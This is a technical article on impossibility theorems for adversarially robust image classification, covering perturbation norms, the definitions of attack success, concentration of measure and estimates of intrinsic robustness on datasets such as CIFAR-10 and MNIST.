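# Impossibility results for adversarially robust learning and the assumptions behind them

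## What an impossibility result for robust learning claims

An impossibility result for adversarially robust learning is a theorem that rules out, under stated assumptions, a classifier that stays accurate when an adversary slightly alters its inputs. A classifier is a function from inputs to labels. For example, it might take a photograph, as a list of D numbers, and return "cat" or "truck". An adversarial example is an input that the adversary has changed by at most a set amount so that the classifier mislabels it. Some of the theorems apply to every possible classifier, while others allow that a robust classifier exists and concern the data, computing time or kind of network needed to get one.

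### Norms, radii and the two kinds of error

A norm measures the size of a perturbation, and this literature mostly uses two. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change the perturbation makes to any single coordinate. The ℓ2 norm is the perturbation's Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The perturbation radius ε is the largest norm that the adversary's perturbation may have.

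CIFAR-10 is a benchmark of small colour photographs in ten classes. Each picture has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so D = 3,072, and each value is a whole number from 0 to 255. An ℓ∞ radius of 8 lets the adversary change every value by up to 8 levels, about 3% of the range. On a scale from 0 to 1 that is 0.031 per value, and a perturbation that uses the full allowance everywhere has ℓ2 length 0.031 × √3072, or about 1.74. An adversary with an ℓ2 radius of 1.74 could make the same change, but could also change just three colour values from 0 to 255, since √3 is about 1.73. The ℓ∞ limit forbids this second change. A theorem for one norm and radius therefore need not hold for another, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, treats both as part of what "robust" means. Some radii are too large to be of interest. *Towards Deep Learning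 Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) points out that an adversary who may move each pixel by more than half its range can turn every image uniformly gray.

A classifier's standard error is the share of unperturbed inputs it gets wrong. Its robust error is the share of inputs for which some allowed perturbation causes a mistake. Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on perturbed images chosen to fool it, a method called adversarial training. With no attack, the network labelled 87.3% of test images correctly, a standard error of 12.7%. Under their strongest attack at ℓ∞ radius 8, it labelled 45.8% correctly. This makes 54.2% a lower bound on its robust error, because the attack may not have found every perturbation that causes a mistake.

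### From the first examples to the theorems

Attacks of this kind on spam filters and malware detectors are older than modern neural networks, but they drew wide attention for their effect on image classifiers. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, used an optimizer to search for the smallest change to an image that would make a network give a chosen wrong label. They got AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, to label a series of pictures "ostrich". The average distortion was about 0.0065 per pixel on a 0-to-1 scale, which is less than two steps on a 0-to-255 scale. Random noise does far less harm. On images of handwritten digits, noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable to a person but left half of the network's answers correct. An optimized distortion of about 0.06 left none correct.

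Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave a simple account of why the chosen direction matters. Suppose a classifier computes a score by multiplying each of D coordinates by a weight and adding the results. An ℓ∞ adversary can move every coordinate by ε in the direction that raises the score. If the weights have average size m, the score rises by εmD. This change grows with D even though each coordinate moves by only ε, so in high dimension many invisible changes add up to a large one. They changed the predicted label of an ImageNet photograph with ε = 0.007, the size of the smallest bit in an 8-bit image.

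Researchers then proposed defenses, but most of them failed. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defenses from that year's ICLR, a large machine learning conference, and broke six completely and one partially. They also noted that one successful attack is enough to refute a defense, whereas a defender has to show that no attack can work. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?*, cited these failures as their reason for asking whether the problem can be solved at all, and several other groups published theorems on the question that year.

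### Three definitions of a successful attack

"The classifier gets it wrong" turns out to be ambiguous. Write h(x) for the label that the classifier gives to x and c(x) for the true label, and let x′ be a point within ε of x. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, sorted the definitions in use by what they compare with h(x′):

- Prediction change: the attack succeeds if h(x′) ≠ h(x), so that the classifier changes its answer.
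- Error region: the attack succeeds if h(x′) ≠ c(x′), so that the answer is wrong by the true label of the perturbed point itself.
- Corrupted instance: the attack succeeds if h(x′) ≠ c(x), so that the answer is wrong by the label of the original point.

Each definition gives its own robust error, and one dimension is enough to see them part. Let the inputs spread evenly over the interval from 0 to 1, let the true label be 1 from 0.5 upward and 0 below, and let the classifier put its cut at 0.6 instead. It errs between 0.5 and 0.6, a standard error of 10%. Now let the adversary move a point by up to 0.05. The prediction can change only for points within 0.05 of the cut, between 0.55 and 0.65, which is 10% of inputs. A point can reach the error region from anywhere between 0.45 and 0.65, which is 20%. Under the corrupted-instance definition the vulnerable points are those with true label 1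 that can get below 0.6, namely those between 0.5 and 0.65, or 15%. (Points below 0.5 cannot reach 0.6, so they are safe.)

| Inputs and classifier (ε = 0.05, true cut at 0.5) | Standard error | Prediction change | Error region | Corrupted instance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs even over 0 to 1, classifier cuts at 0.6 | 10% | 10% | 20% | 15% |
| Inputs even over 0 to 1, classifier cuts at 0.5 | 0% | 10% | 0% | 10% |
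| Inputs only in 0 to 0.25 and 0.75 to 1, classifier cuts at 0.72 | 0% | 4% | 4% | 4% |

The second row, which matters most for what follows, shows a perfect classifier. Its error region is empty, so its robust error under the error-region definition is zero at every radius. Under the other two definitions it fails on 10% of inputs, because those inputs lie so close to the true boundary that a small perturbation moves them across it. Diochnos and colleagues gave two conditions under which the definitions agree: the classifier is right on the original points, and every point within ε of an input has the same true label as that input. Both conditions hold in the third row, where no inputs lie near the true boundary, so all three definitions give the same robust error.

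Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) observed in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, a study of how image size affects attacks, that the three definitions are nearly equivalent in practice for photographs, because classifiers are accurate and perturbations are small. In other settings the definitions can give very different results. Diochnos and colleagues worked out the case of monotone conjunctions, rules that label a string of bits positive when every bit on a certain list equals 1. If the true rule lists 4 bits, the learned rule lists 100, and the strings are drawn at random, an adversary has to flip about 50 bits on average to change the learned rule's answer, but at most 5 on average to reach a string where that answer is wrong. The learned rule is therefore very robust under the definition that requires a changed answer and fragile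 under the one that requires a wrong answer.

Some theorems appear to conflict only because they use different definitions. *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) gives this explanation for why a proof that accuracy and robustness can conflict is compatible with bounds under which lower standard error helps robustness. A theorem's formal statement is a safer source for its definition than the paper's introduction. For example, *Adversarial examples from computational constraints* (Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn, 2018) opens with the error-region definition but proves its results using the label of the original point. All three definitions remain in use, and *Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms* (2026) builds on them.

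### Why a slight expansion can fill the space

Under the error-region definition, robust error is the probability of the error region's ε-expansion, which is the region together with every point within distance ε of it. In the one-dimensional example, the error region ran from 0.5 to 0.6 and its expansion from 0.45 to 0.65, so the robust error was the probability that a point falls between 0.45 and 0.65. Many of the proofs rely on this fact because it turns a lower bound on how much sets expand into a lower bound on robust error.

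On a line, a small ε adds little to a set. In high dimension it can add almost everything. Consider the surface of a sphere of radius 1 in D dimensions, with points spread evenly over it, and take one half, say everything south of the equator. Shafahi and colleagues used a known bound: the ε-expansion of the half sphere, with distance measured along the surface, covers at least

1 − √(π/8) · exp(−(D − 1)ε²/2)

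of the whole. Set ε = 0.1, which is small when two random points are typically about 1.57 apart. On the ordinary sphere, D = 3, a strip of that width raises the coverage from 50% to about 55%. At D = 1,000 the bound gives 99.6%. At D = 3,072, the dimension of a CIFAR-10 image, it leaves out fewer than one point in seven million.

The reason is that the squares of the D coordinates of a point on the sphere add up to 1, so a typical coordinate has size about 1/√D. Height above the equator is one such coordinate, and for D = 3,072 it is typically about 0.018. A step of 0.1 is more than five times that, so nearly the whole sphere lies within one step of the equator. By the isoperimetric inequality on the sphere, any set that covers at least half of the sphere, whatever its shape, expands at least as much as the half sphere does.

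A distribution has concentration of measure when nearly all its probability lies close to every set whose probability is not tiny. This property depends on both the distribution and the distance used, and high dimension alone does not produce it. For example, if the probability is split evenly between two small clusters at opposite poles of the same sphere, the points within 0.1 of one cluster hold only half the probability, whatever the dimension D. The inevitability theorems for data spread over a sphere or a cube hold because such data cannot cluster in this way.

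### Four different claims

Bubeck and colleagues listed four possible reasons why every classifier known in 2018 was vulnerable: no robust classifier exists, finding one takes too much data, finding one takes too much computation, or nobody has yet found the right algorithm. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity*, added that the classifiers in use may be too simple to be robust. Theorems now support four kinds of claims, and each kind needs a different check.

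A theorem that **no robust classifier exists** fixes a distribution and a radius and bounds the robust error of every classifier from below, even with unlimited data and computing power. Whether it applies to real data depends above all on whether the data's probability spreads out as the proof requires. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues found that real image classes occupy a share of the space that shrinks exponentially as resolution rises, which is far from what most of these proofs assume. The definition of a successful attack also matters. Under the error-region definition, a perfect classifier is always robust, so the theorem can only cover classifiers with some minimum standard error. Bubeck and colleagues and Nakkiran both argued that people seem to classify photographs robustly, if not without error. This is good evidence that a robust classifier for photographs exists, but it doesn't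 show how many examples a machine would need to learn one.

**No learner always finds a robust classifier from n examples.** In this kind of result, every distribution in some class has a robust classifier, but for every learning method there is a distribution in the class on which n examples are too few. The result depends on the class. If it contained a single known distribution, the learner could start with the right classifier and would need no data, so the difficulty comes entirely from having to tell the possible distributions apart. Bubeck and colleagues showed that the number of examples needed is often moderate. If a list of N classifiers contains a robust one for every distribution in the class, the learner can count each candidate's robust mistakes on the training set and keep the candidate with the fewest. A bad candidate rarely does well on many examples, and to make this true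 of all N candidates at once, the number of examples has to grow only with the logarithm of N. Even 2^D candidates therefore require only roughly D examples, up to a constant factor. However, the procedure has to check all 2^D candidates, which no computer could do for an image.

**No algorithm finds a robust classifier in feasible time.** In theorems of this kind, a robust classifier exists and there is enough data to identify it, but no algorithm can find it fast, which usually means in time polynomial in D. Nearly all of these theorems depend on an unproved hardness assumption or a restriction to certain algorithms, and that is what to check. Bubeck and colleagues restricted the learner to statistical queries, which return averages over the data instead of individual examples. In *Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results*, Degwekar, Nakkiran and Vaikuntanathan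 (2019) assumed in one construction that one-way functions (easy to compute but hard to invert) exist, and in another that it is hard to recover a hidden parity rule from noisy bits. They also built tasks in which a robust classifier exists but none can be run in feasible time, even once found.

**A given model or training procedure does not produce a robust classifier.** This kind of claim depends on the architecture, and on the training method if the theorem names one. In an example from Nakkiran, the label is +1 or −1, and each of D coordinates equals the label with probability 0.51 and its opposite with probability 0.49. With D = 10,000, the sum of the coordinates leans towards the right label by about 200, with a standard deviation of about 100, so its sign is wrong only about 2% of the time. An ℓ∞ adversary with ε = 0.5 can move that sum by 5,000 and reverse nearly every answer. Every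 other linear classifier also has a robust error above some constant, however large D grows. But rounding every coordinate back to +1 or −1 before adding removes the effect of the attack, so a robust classifier exists, is easy to find and runs quickly. The impossibility holds only for linear models.

Experiments can mislead in the same way. Neural networks trained to tell points on one high-dimensional sphere from points on a larger one around it had adversarial examples near most points, which was taken as evidence that such examples are inevitable. Bubeck and colleagues replied that a simple rule based on a point's distance from the centre solves the task robustly, so the failure was due to the networks. Such failures may occur because a network is too small. Mądry and colleagues found that small networks that could learn to classify accurately with ordinary training gave every image the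 same label when trained against a strong attack. But a large enough network can fail too. Goodfellow and colleagues had already noted that the theorem that networks can represent any function does not guarantee that training will find the right one.

Bubeck and colleagues called their four possibilities mutually exclusive, which is true as worded because the computational one presupposes that the data suffice. Nakkiran noted that the claims can overlap in practice, and his second construction is an example. The input is a string of bits z plus one extra coordinate, equal to ε or 0, that reveals the label. The label is g(z), where g is a function that takes exponential time to compute noticeably better than by guessing. A linear classifier that reads the extra coordinate has no standard error. An adversary with radius ε below one half can erase that coordinate but cannot hide the bits, so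 a classifier that rounds the bits and computes g is robust. Replacing the linear model with a larger network was enough in the rounding example, but here it does not help unless the network is exponentially large.

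## When a small test error implies widespread vulnerability

If the data have concentration of measure, almost every input is close to the error region of a classifier that gets 1% of inputs wrong, so an adversary can push almost any input into that region. Without concentration, the classifier's mistakes could all lie far from most other inputs. Several theorems use concentration to turn a classifier's standard error into a lower bound on its robust error, under the error-region definition of a successful attack.

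### Two concentric spheres

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, studied the task of classifying points by which of two concentric spheres they lie on. Half of the points are spread evenly over a sphere of radius 1, and the other half over a sphere of radius 1.3. Most of the experiments used dimension D = 500. Bubeck and colleagues noted that a rule based on distance from the centre solves this task robustly.

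"Adversarial Spheres" trained a network with two hidden layers to classify points on two concentric spheres. After training on 50 million points, the network made no mistakes on 20 million new ones. A search for errors then moved points along their own sphere, which kept their true labels unchanged. From a random point on the inner sphere, the nearest error found was on average 0.18 away. By comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. In fewer than 100 dimensions the search found no errors, although some may have existed.

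A simpler network shows how a classifier can be nearly perfect and still have errors near most points. After rotating the input, it computes a weighted sum of squared coordinates, a₁z₁² + … + a_D z_D², and classifies the point as inner when the sum is below 1. The squared coordinates add up to 1 on the inner sphere and 1.69 on the outer one, so the network is perfect exactly when every weight lies between 1/1.69 (about 0.59) and 1. If a₁ were 1.2, the network would mislabel the inner point whose first coordinate is 1 and whose other coordinates are 0. After training on one million points, the network had more than 300 of its 500 weights outside this range. It still made no mistakes on 20 million test points, because the sum for a typical point depends on hundreds of weights, whose deviations average out. But an adversary can move the point in directions where the deviations don't average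 out. With 50 million training points, all the weights fell within the range, so the network had no errors.

Gilmer and colleagues also proved a bound that holds for every classifier on this task. If a classifier labels a share p of the inner sphere correctly, with p at least one half, the mean distance from a point on that sphere to the nearest error is at most about

Φ⁻¹(p)/√D.

Here Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.99) = 2.33, because 99% of values fall below 2.33. The proof uses a known theorem that, of all regions of a given size on a sphere, a cap (the piece sliced off by a flat cut) is farthest from a random point on average. Each coordinate of a random point is close to normal with standard deviation 1/√D. A cap that covers 1% of the sphere therefore begins 2.33 standard deviations above the equator,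 which for D = 500 is a height of only 0.104. Most points lie near the equator, so they are about that far from the cap.

Better accuracy increases this distance very slowly. At an error rate of one in ten million, the cap begins 5.2 standard deviations up, which allows a mean distance of about 0.23. Reducing the error rate 100,000-fold therefore little more than doubles the distance.

Gilmer and colleagues trained 60 networks to see how close they come to the limit. They used three designs, the largest with eight layers and 29 million parameters, and trained each on five amounts of data, with four random starts for each amount. Wherever the error rate was high enough to measure, the mean distance to the nearest error was close to the best possible for that rate. Rearranging the same amount of error would therefore have increased the distance only slightly, so on this task a network can become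 much more robust only by making fewer errors.

### A theorem for any distribution

Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018), in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, generalized the result beyond spheres. Their theorem depends on the concentration function of the data. Write κ(α, ε) for the smallest probability that the ε-expansion of a set can have when the set itself has probability at least α:

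κ(α, ε) = inf { P(E_ε) : P(E) ≥ α },

where E_ε is the ε-expansion of E. The theorem is that **a classifier with standard error α has robust error at least κ(α, ε)**.

For the proof, let E be the classifier's error region, whose probability is the standard error α. Under the error-region definition, the robust error is P(E_ε). Since E is one of the sets that the definition of κ ranges over, P(E_ε) is at least κ(α, ε).

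This bound is tight without further assumptions. For any set E, a classifier that gives the true label outside E and a wrong label inside it has error region exactly E. The highest robust accuracy of any classifier with standard error at least α is therefore 1 − κ(α, ε). In *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, Mahloujifar and colleagues named this quantity the intrinsic robustness of the data.

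The difficulty is in finding κ. For many distributions, the known expansion bounds apply only to sets with probability at least one half, so the 2018 proof expands a small error region to nearly the whole space in two steps. Suppose that the ε₁-expansion of any set with probability at least one half leaves out probability less than α. Let E be an error region with probability α, and suppose, for contradiction, that its ε₁-expansion has probability at most one half. Then the set S of points outside that expansion has probability at least one half, so the ε₁-expansion of S leaves out less than α and must contain some point of E. That point is within ε₁ of a point of S, but every point of S is farther than ε₁ from E, which is a contradiction. The ε₁-expansion of E therefore has probability greater than one half. Expanding it again by ε₂ covers nearly everything, at a total radius of ε₁ + ε₂.

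The total radius is small for a large class of distributions called normal Lévy families. For these distributions, the ε-expansion of any set with probability at least one half leaves out a probability of at most k₁·exp(−k₂ε²D), where k₁ and k₂ are constants and distances are scaled so that typical ones stay near 1 as D grows. The class includes uniform distributions on a sphere or a cube and standard Gaussian distributions. If the standard error stays constant as D grows, an adversary can bring the robust error as close to 100% as desired with perturbations that shrink like 1/√D. A falling standard error does not help unless it falls exponentially fast in D.

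The theorem also covers adversaries who may change a limited number of coordinates by any amount. The coordinates must be independent, but each may have any distribution. Mahloujifar and colleagues used Talagrand's result that if a set has probability α, then all but at most exp(−b²/D)/α of the probability lies within b coordinate changes of it. For D = 3,072 and a standard error of 1%, the adversary can reach the error region from 99% of inputs by changing at most 169 coordinates (5.5%). Photographs do not meet the independence condition, because neighbouring pixels tend to have similar values.

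A nearby error might exist but be too hard for an adversary to find. *Computational Concentration of Measure* (2019) gives polynomial-time attacks when the coordinates are independent and the standard error is at least one over some polynomial in D.

### The Gaussian case

Suppose that an input has D independent coordinates, each normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Under the ℓ2 norm the concentration function then has an exact formula:

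κ(α, ε) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(α) + ε).

This is the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, which Borell and, separately, Sudakov and Tsirelson proved in the 1970s. The slowest-expanding set is a half-space, the set of all points on one side of a flat boundary. For example, the points whose first coordinate is below Φ⁻¹(α) have probability α. Their ε-expansion consists of the points whose first coordinate is below Φ⁻¹(α) + ε, which gives the formula. The hard part is proving that no other set with the same probability expands less.

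A standard error of 1% gives Φ⁻¹(0.01) = −2.33, so the robust error is at least 9% at ε = 1, 37% at ε = 2, 75% at ε = 3 and 99% at ε = 4.65. These bounds are the same in every dimension, but the typical length of an input, √D, grows with D. A perturbation of length 4.65 is almost three times as long as a typical input in 3 dimensions, where √D is about 1.7, but only 8% as long in 3,072 dimensions, where √D is about 55.

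| Standard error | Radius where robust error is at least 50% | Radius where robust error is at least 99% | 99% radius as share of typical length (D = 3,072) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.28 | 3.61 | 6.5% |
| 1% | 2.33 | 4.65 | 8.4% |
| 0.1% | 3.09 | 5.42 | 9.8% |
| 0.0001% | 4.75 | 7.08 | 12.8% |

The theorem does not constrain a perfect classifier, because an empty error region cannot expand, but it usually does constrain an almost perfect one. For example, to keep robust error at 1% on these Gaussian data against perturbations one tenth as long as a typical input (ε = 5.54), a classifier needs a standard error of at most about two in a quadrillion, which is too small for any test set to confirm.

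Real data rarely vary equally in all directions, and this weakens the bound. Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*, extended the inequality to Gaussian data with any covariance. Under the ℓ2 norm the formula becomes Φ(Φ⁻¹(α) + ε/s), where s is the standard deviation in the direction in which the data vary most. If one of the 3,072 coordinates has a standard deviation of 10 and the others stay at 1, the typical length of an input rises only from 55 to 56, but the radius at which a 1% standard error forces a 99% robust error rises from 4.65 to 46.5. The radius grows because an error region at the far end of the long direction is far from nearly all the data.

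### Noisy photographs

One way to make the Gaussian assumption true for photographs is to add Gaussian noise to them. In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) added independent normal noise with standard deviation σ to every colour value of a photograph, so the noisy versions of that photograph follow a Gaussian distribution. If a classifier mislabels a share α of these versions, with α below one half, then at least half of them lie within a distance of −σΦ⁻¹(α) of a misclassified image.

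For σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, that distance is 0.23. The noise has a typical length of 5.54 on a CIFAR-10 image, so a chosen perturbation can cause an error at less than a twentieth of that length. Ford and colleagues tested five networks on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet, a larger collection of photographs. The distances from noisy images to the nearest errors they could find were close to the maximum possible given the networks' error rates. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training increased these distances mainly by reducing errors on noisy images.

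The inequality applies to the noisy versions of a photograph, not to the original at their centre. The original's distance to the nearest error equals −σΦ⁻¹(α) when the classifier's boundary is flat. For most of the test images, the distance was close to that value, but this is not guaranteed. One exception was an adversarially trained network for MNIST, a dataset of 28 × 28 grey images of handwritten digits. It resisted small perturbations better than an ordinary network but did not make fewer mistakes in noise. Errors in noise are also difficult to remove. Ford and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on images with noise of σ = 0.15, and it correctly labelled 99.9% of its noisy training images but only 77.5% of noisy test images.

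### Estimating the concentration function

Nobody has a formula for the distribution of ordinary photographs, so applying the theorem to them requires estimating κ from samples. Gilmer and colleagues made a first attempt on MNIST. They placed a half-space at the far end of the direction in which the images vary most and adjusted it to hold 1% of them. The mean ℓ2 distance from an image to this half-space was 6.59, but the mean distance to an error of an ordinary network with 0.7% test error was only 1.3. The error rate alone therefore does not explain why errors on MNIST are so close to the images.

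In 2019, Mahloujifar and colleagues developed a general method. It searches for a set that holds a share α of the sampled images and whose expansion takes in as few other samples as possible. The result is meaningful only if the search restricts the shapes of the sets. Sampled images lie far apart, so without a restriction one could choose 5% of them, draw a tiny ball around each and find that the expansion reaches no other sample. New images from the same distribution would almost never fall in those balls, so the set would have far less than 5% of the true probability.

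Mahloujifar and colleagues therefore limited the search to sets made from a moderate number of simple shapes. For ℓ2 perturbations these sets were unions of balls, and for ℓ∞ perturbations they were everything outside a collection of boxes. They proved that the best such set gives the true value of κ in the limit, if the number of shapes T grows and the number of samples grows at least as fast as T⁴. Finding the best set is too hard, so they used a heuristic. Their program grouped images from the densest parts of the data into clusters, put a box around each cluster and took the rest of the space as the error region. This was meant to keep the error region away from dense clusters, where expanding it would quickly take in many more images.

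On CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, the best region they found held 5.9% of test images, and its expansion held 18.1%. They also searched for a region whose share of test images was close to the standard error of Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network. The expansion of that region held 29% of test images, while attacks on the network itself succeed on more than half. On MNIST at radius 0.3 the gap was much smaller, with 8.3% in the expansion and attacks succeeding on 10.7%, and they concluded that an adversarially trained network was already close to the limit on that dataset.

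Prescott and colleagues overturned this conclusion by replacing the boxes with half-spaces, which are optimal for some Gaussian distributions and easier to search. A half-space contains the points x for which w₁x₁ + … + w_Dx_D + b ≤ 0. An ℓ∞ perturbation of size ε can change this sum by at most ε(|w₁| + … + |w_D|), so expanding a half-space by ε gives another half-space, and a program can count exactly how many images it contains. A good half-space needs a direction in which the images vary widely but the absolute weights have a small sum. To find one, they started from the principal components of the data, the perpendicular directions that capture most of its variation. They adjusted each one by raising its entries to various powers and kept the half-space that expanded least.

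They first compared the methods on artificial Gaussian data in 784 dimensions, where the true value of κ is known. For α = 5% and ε = 1, it is 25.95%. Half-spaces gave an estimate of 26.4%, and boxes gave 89.8%. Half-spaces are the right shape for Gaussian data, so this comparison favours them, but they also gave lower estimates than boxes on every image dataset. In the table, Fashion-MNIST contains greyscale images of clothing, and SVHN contains photographs of house numbers.

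| Data and ℓ∞ radius | Minimum standard error | Estimated lowest robust error, boxes (2019) | Estimated lowest robust error, half-spaces (2021) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 1% | 3.6% | 1.4% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 1% | 7.2% | 1.8% |
| MNIST, 0.4 | 1% | 9.9% | 2.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 5% | 8.1% | 5.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 4/255 | 5% | 13.7% | 5.7% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 5% | 18.1% | 6.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 16/255 | 5% | 28.8% | 7.3% |
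| Fashion-MNIST, 0.3 | 5% | 17.5% | 8.0% |
| SVHN, 0.01 | 5% | 10.2% | 5.6% |

### What an estimate proves

The CIFAR-10 figure of 6.3% is evidence that a slowly expanding region exists, with about 5% of images inside it and about 6% inside its expansion. A better search might find a region that expands even less, so κ could be lower than the estimate, though not below 5%, the probability of the region before it expands. Apart from sampling error, κ cannot be much higher, because Prescott and colleagues measured the region on images they had not used to choose it. For a classifier with a 5% standard error, the theorem therefore cannot guarantee a robust error much above 6% at this radius, so concentration of measure does not explain why trained networks have done so much worse.

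The estimate does not show that any learner can find a classifier this robust. The classifier gives the true label everywhere outside the half-space and a wrong label inside it. Building it requires knowing the true label of almost every image, which is the original problem. Too little data or computing time could still prevent a learner from finding it.

The estimate also doesn't use labels. If some photographs of cats lay within 8/255 of photographs of dogs, an adversary could attack even a perfect classifier on those photographs under the prediction-change and corrupted-instance definitions, but the estimate would stay the same. A low κ is therefore encouraging for the usual kind of robustness only if small perturbations preserve the true label.

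### Errors where labels are uncertain

Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty*, argued that the slowest-expanding region is often an implausible place for a classifier's mistakes. They gave an example with two Gaussian clusters, one for each class, where the true boundary runs midway between them. The region that expands least is a half-space at the end of one cluster farthest from the other class. Any sensible learner would label these points correctly and make its mistakes near the boundary. The resulting limit on robustness is correct, but a classifier would reach it only by making its mistakes in that implausible region.

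They therefore restricted the search to regions where people disagree about the label. They defined an image's label uncertainty as 1 minus the share of people who chose the dataset's label, plus the share who chose the most popular alternative. If 60% of people call an image a cat, as the dataset does, and 30% call it a dog, its label uncertainty is 1 − 0.6 + 0.3 = 0.7. A score of 0 means everyone agrees with the dataset, and a score of 2 means everyone prefers the same other label. The human labels came from CIFAR-10H, which records how people labelled the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. More than 80% of the images scored below 0.1.

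Classifiers tend to fail on the uncertain images. For the leading adversarially trained networks of the time, misclassified images had an average label uncertainty between 0.17 and 0.23, compared with less than 0.1 for the whole test set. Zhang and Evans repeated the search, this time requiring an error region to have an average label uncertainty of at least 0.17 and using unions of cubes for ℓ∞ perturbations. At radius 8/255 and a standard error of 8%, the estimated limit on robust accuracy fell from about 90% to about 82%. The best network at that standard error reached 66%. Uncertain labels thus accounted for about a third of the gap between the old limit and the best network's robust accuracy.

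Zhang and Evans described 82% as an upper limit on robust accuracy, but their search was also a shortcut. A more thorough search could find a slower-expanding region and raise the limit, as happened when half-spaces replaced boxes. The 0.17 threshold also describes the mistakes of existing networks, so the limit need not apply to a future classifier whose mistakes fall elsewhere. Few datasets come with labels from many people. Zhang and Evans tried using a model's own predictions to find doubtful labels in CIFAR-10, but the labels it flagged did not match the images that people found doubtful.

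They also tested using the scores to let a classifier decline to answer on uncertain images. When one adversarially trained network skipped the 2% of test images with uncertainty above 0.7, its robust accuracy on the rest rose from 59.5% to 60.4%. Skipping 2% of the images could have raised it to 60.7% at most, so the network got roughly 85% of the skipped images wrong under attack.

### Larger images

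These estimates all come from images of at most 32 × 32 pixels. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues noted in 2026 that earlier work had not tracked how concentration changes when the same images have more pixels. They made versions of three image collections at several resolutions and measured the volume each class occupies instead of estimating κ. Volume matters because, as Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023) proved in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, a robust classifier can exist only if at least one class has nearly all its probability in an exponentially small volume. Pal and colleagues call such data "concentrated", but the survey *It Is All About Data* (2023) uses the same word for data with concentration of measure, which makes robustness harder.

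As resolution rose in the 2026 study, the classes filled a smaller and smaller share of the space, yet the networks became easier to attack, and attacks needed less distortion per pixel. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues left open whether the cause is the geometry of the data or the design of the networks.

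## When every classifier is vulnerable, however accurate

Unlike the error-region bounds, some theorems constrain even a perfect classifier. These theorems use the corrupted-instance or prediction-change definition of a successful attack, under which even a perfect classifier fails on inputs close to the border between two labels. Whether many inputs must lie near that border depends on how widely each class spreads through the input space.

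### The theorem for data on a sphere

Shafahi and colleagues considered classes of points on a sphere of radius 1 in D dimensions. Their theorem uses one number from the data, the density peak U of a class. This is the class's highest density divided by the density of points spread evenly over the whole sphere. U is 1 for a class spread evenly over the sphere and 2 for a class spread evenly over half of it.

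Suppose that a classifier gives label c to at most half of the sphere. Then, with probability at least

1 − U · √(π/8) · exp(−(D − 1)ε²/2),

a random point of class c either has the wrong label already or lies within ε, measured along the surface, of a point with another label. The proof takes four steps:

1. Let R be the set of points that the classifier labels c. Since R covers at most half of the sphere, the rest of the sphere covers at least half.
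2. By the isoperimetric inequality, the ε-expansion of the rest covers at least as much as the ε-expansion of a half sphere.
3. A point of class c is safe only if it lies in R and no point with another label lies within ε of it. The safe points are therefore outside the expansion, and by the earlier bound for a half sphere they cover at most √(π/8) · exp(−(D − 1)ε²/2) of the sphere.
4. The density of class c is nowhere more than U times the even density, so the probability that a point of the class is safe is at most U times that share. Subtracting it from 1 gives the bound.

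The proof does not depend on where the other classes lie or how accurate the classifier is, but it does require that label c cover at most half of the sphere. One label can cover more than half. For example, a classifier that answers "dog" everywhere is perfectly robust on dogs and wrong on everything else. With two equally common classes, the theorem therefore guarantees failures only among half of the inputs.

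For D = 3,072, ε = 0.1 and an evenly spread class, the safe share is at most 1.3 × 10⁻⁷, or about one point in 7.4 million. This limit grows in proportion to the density peak U, so once U exceeds about 7.4 million, the limit is above 1 and guarantees nothing.

A peak density of 7.4 million is modest in so many dimensions. A class has about this density if it is spread evenly over a cap that begins about five degrees north of the equator. Such a cap would cover 45% of a globe's surface, but it covers only about one part in 7.4 million of the sphere in 3,072 dimensions, because nearly all of the northern half lies in the narrow strip between the equator and the cap. A class can therefore be almost as wide in angle as a half sphere and still be too dense for the theorem.

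### The theorem for images in a cube

Images with D values between 0 and 1 fill a cube, not a sphere, and nobody knows which sets in a cube expand least. Shafahi and colleagues therefore used the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality. Applying the normal cumulative distribution function Φ to each of D independent standard normal numbers gives a point uniformly distributed over the cube. The slope of Φ is at most 1/√(2π), or about 0.4, so a step of length √(2π)·ε between Gaussian points becomes a step of length at most ε in the cube. Sets in the cube therefore expand at least as much within a radius of ε as the corresponding Gaussian sets do within a radius of √(2π)·ε, which is about 2.5 times as large.

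The rest of the proof is the same as on the sphere. If label c covers at most half of the cube, a random point of class c is misclassified or has an adversarial example within ℓ2 distance ε, with probability at least

1 − U · exp(−πε²)/(2πε).

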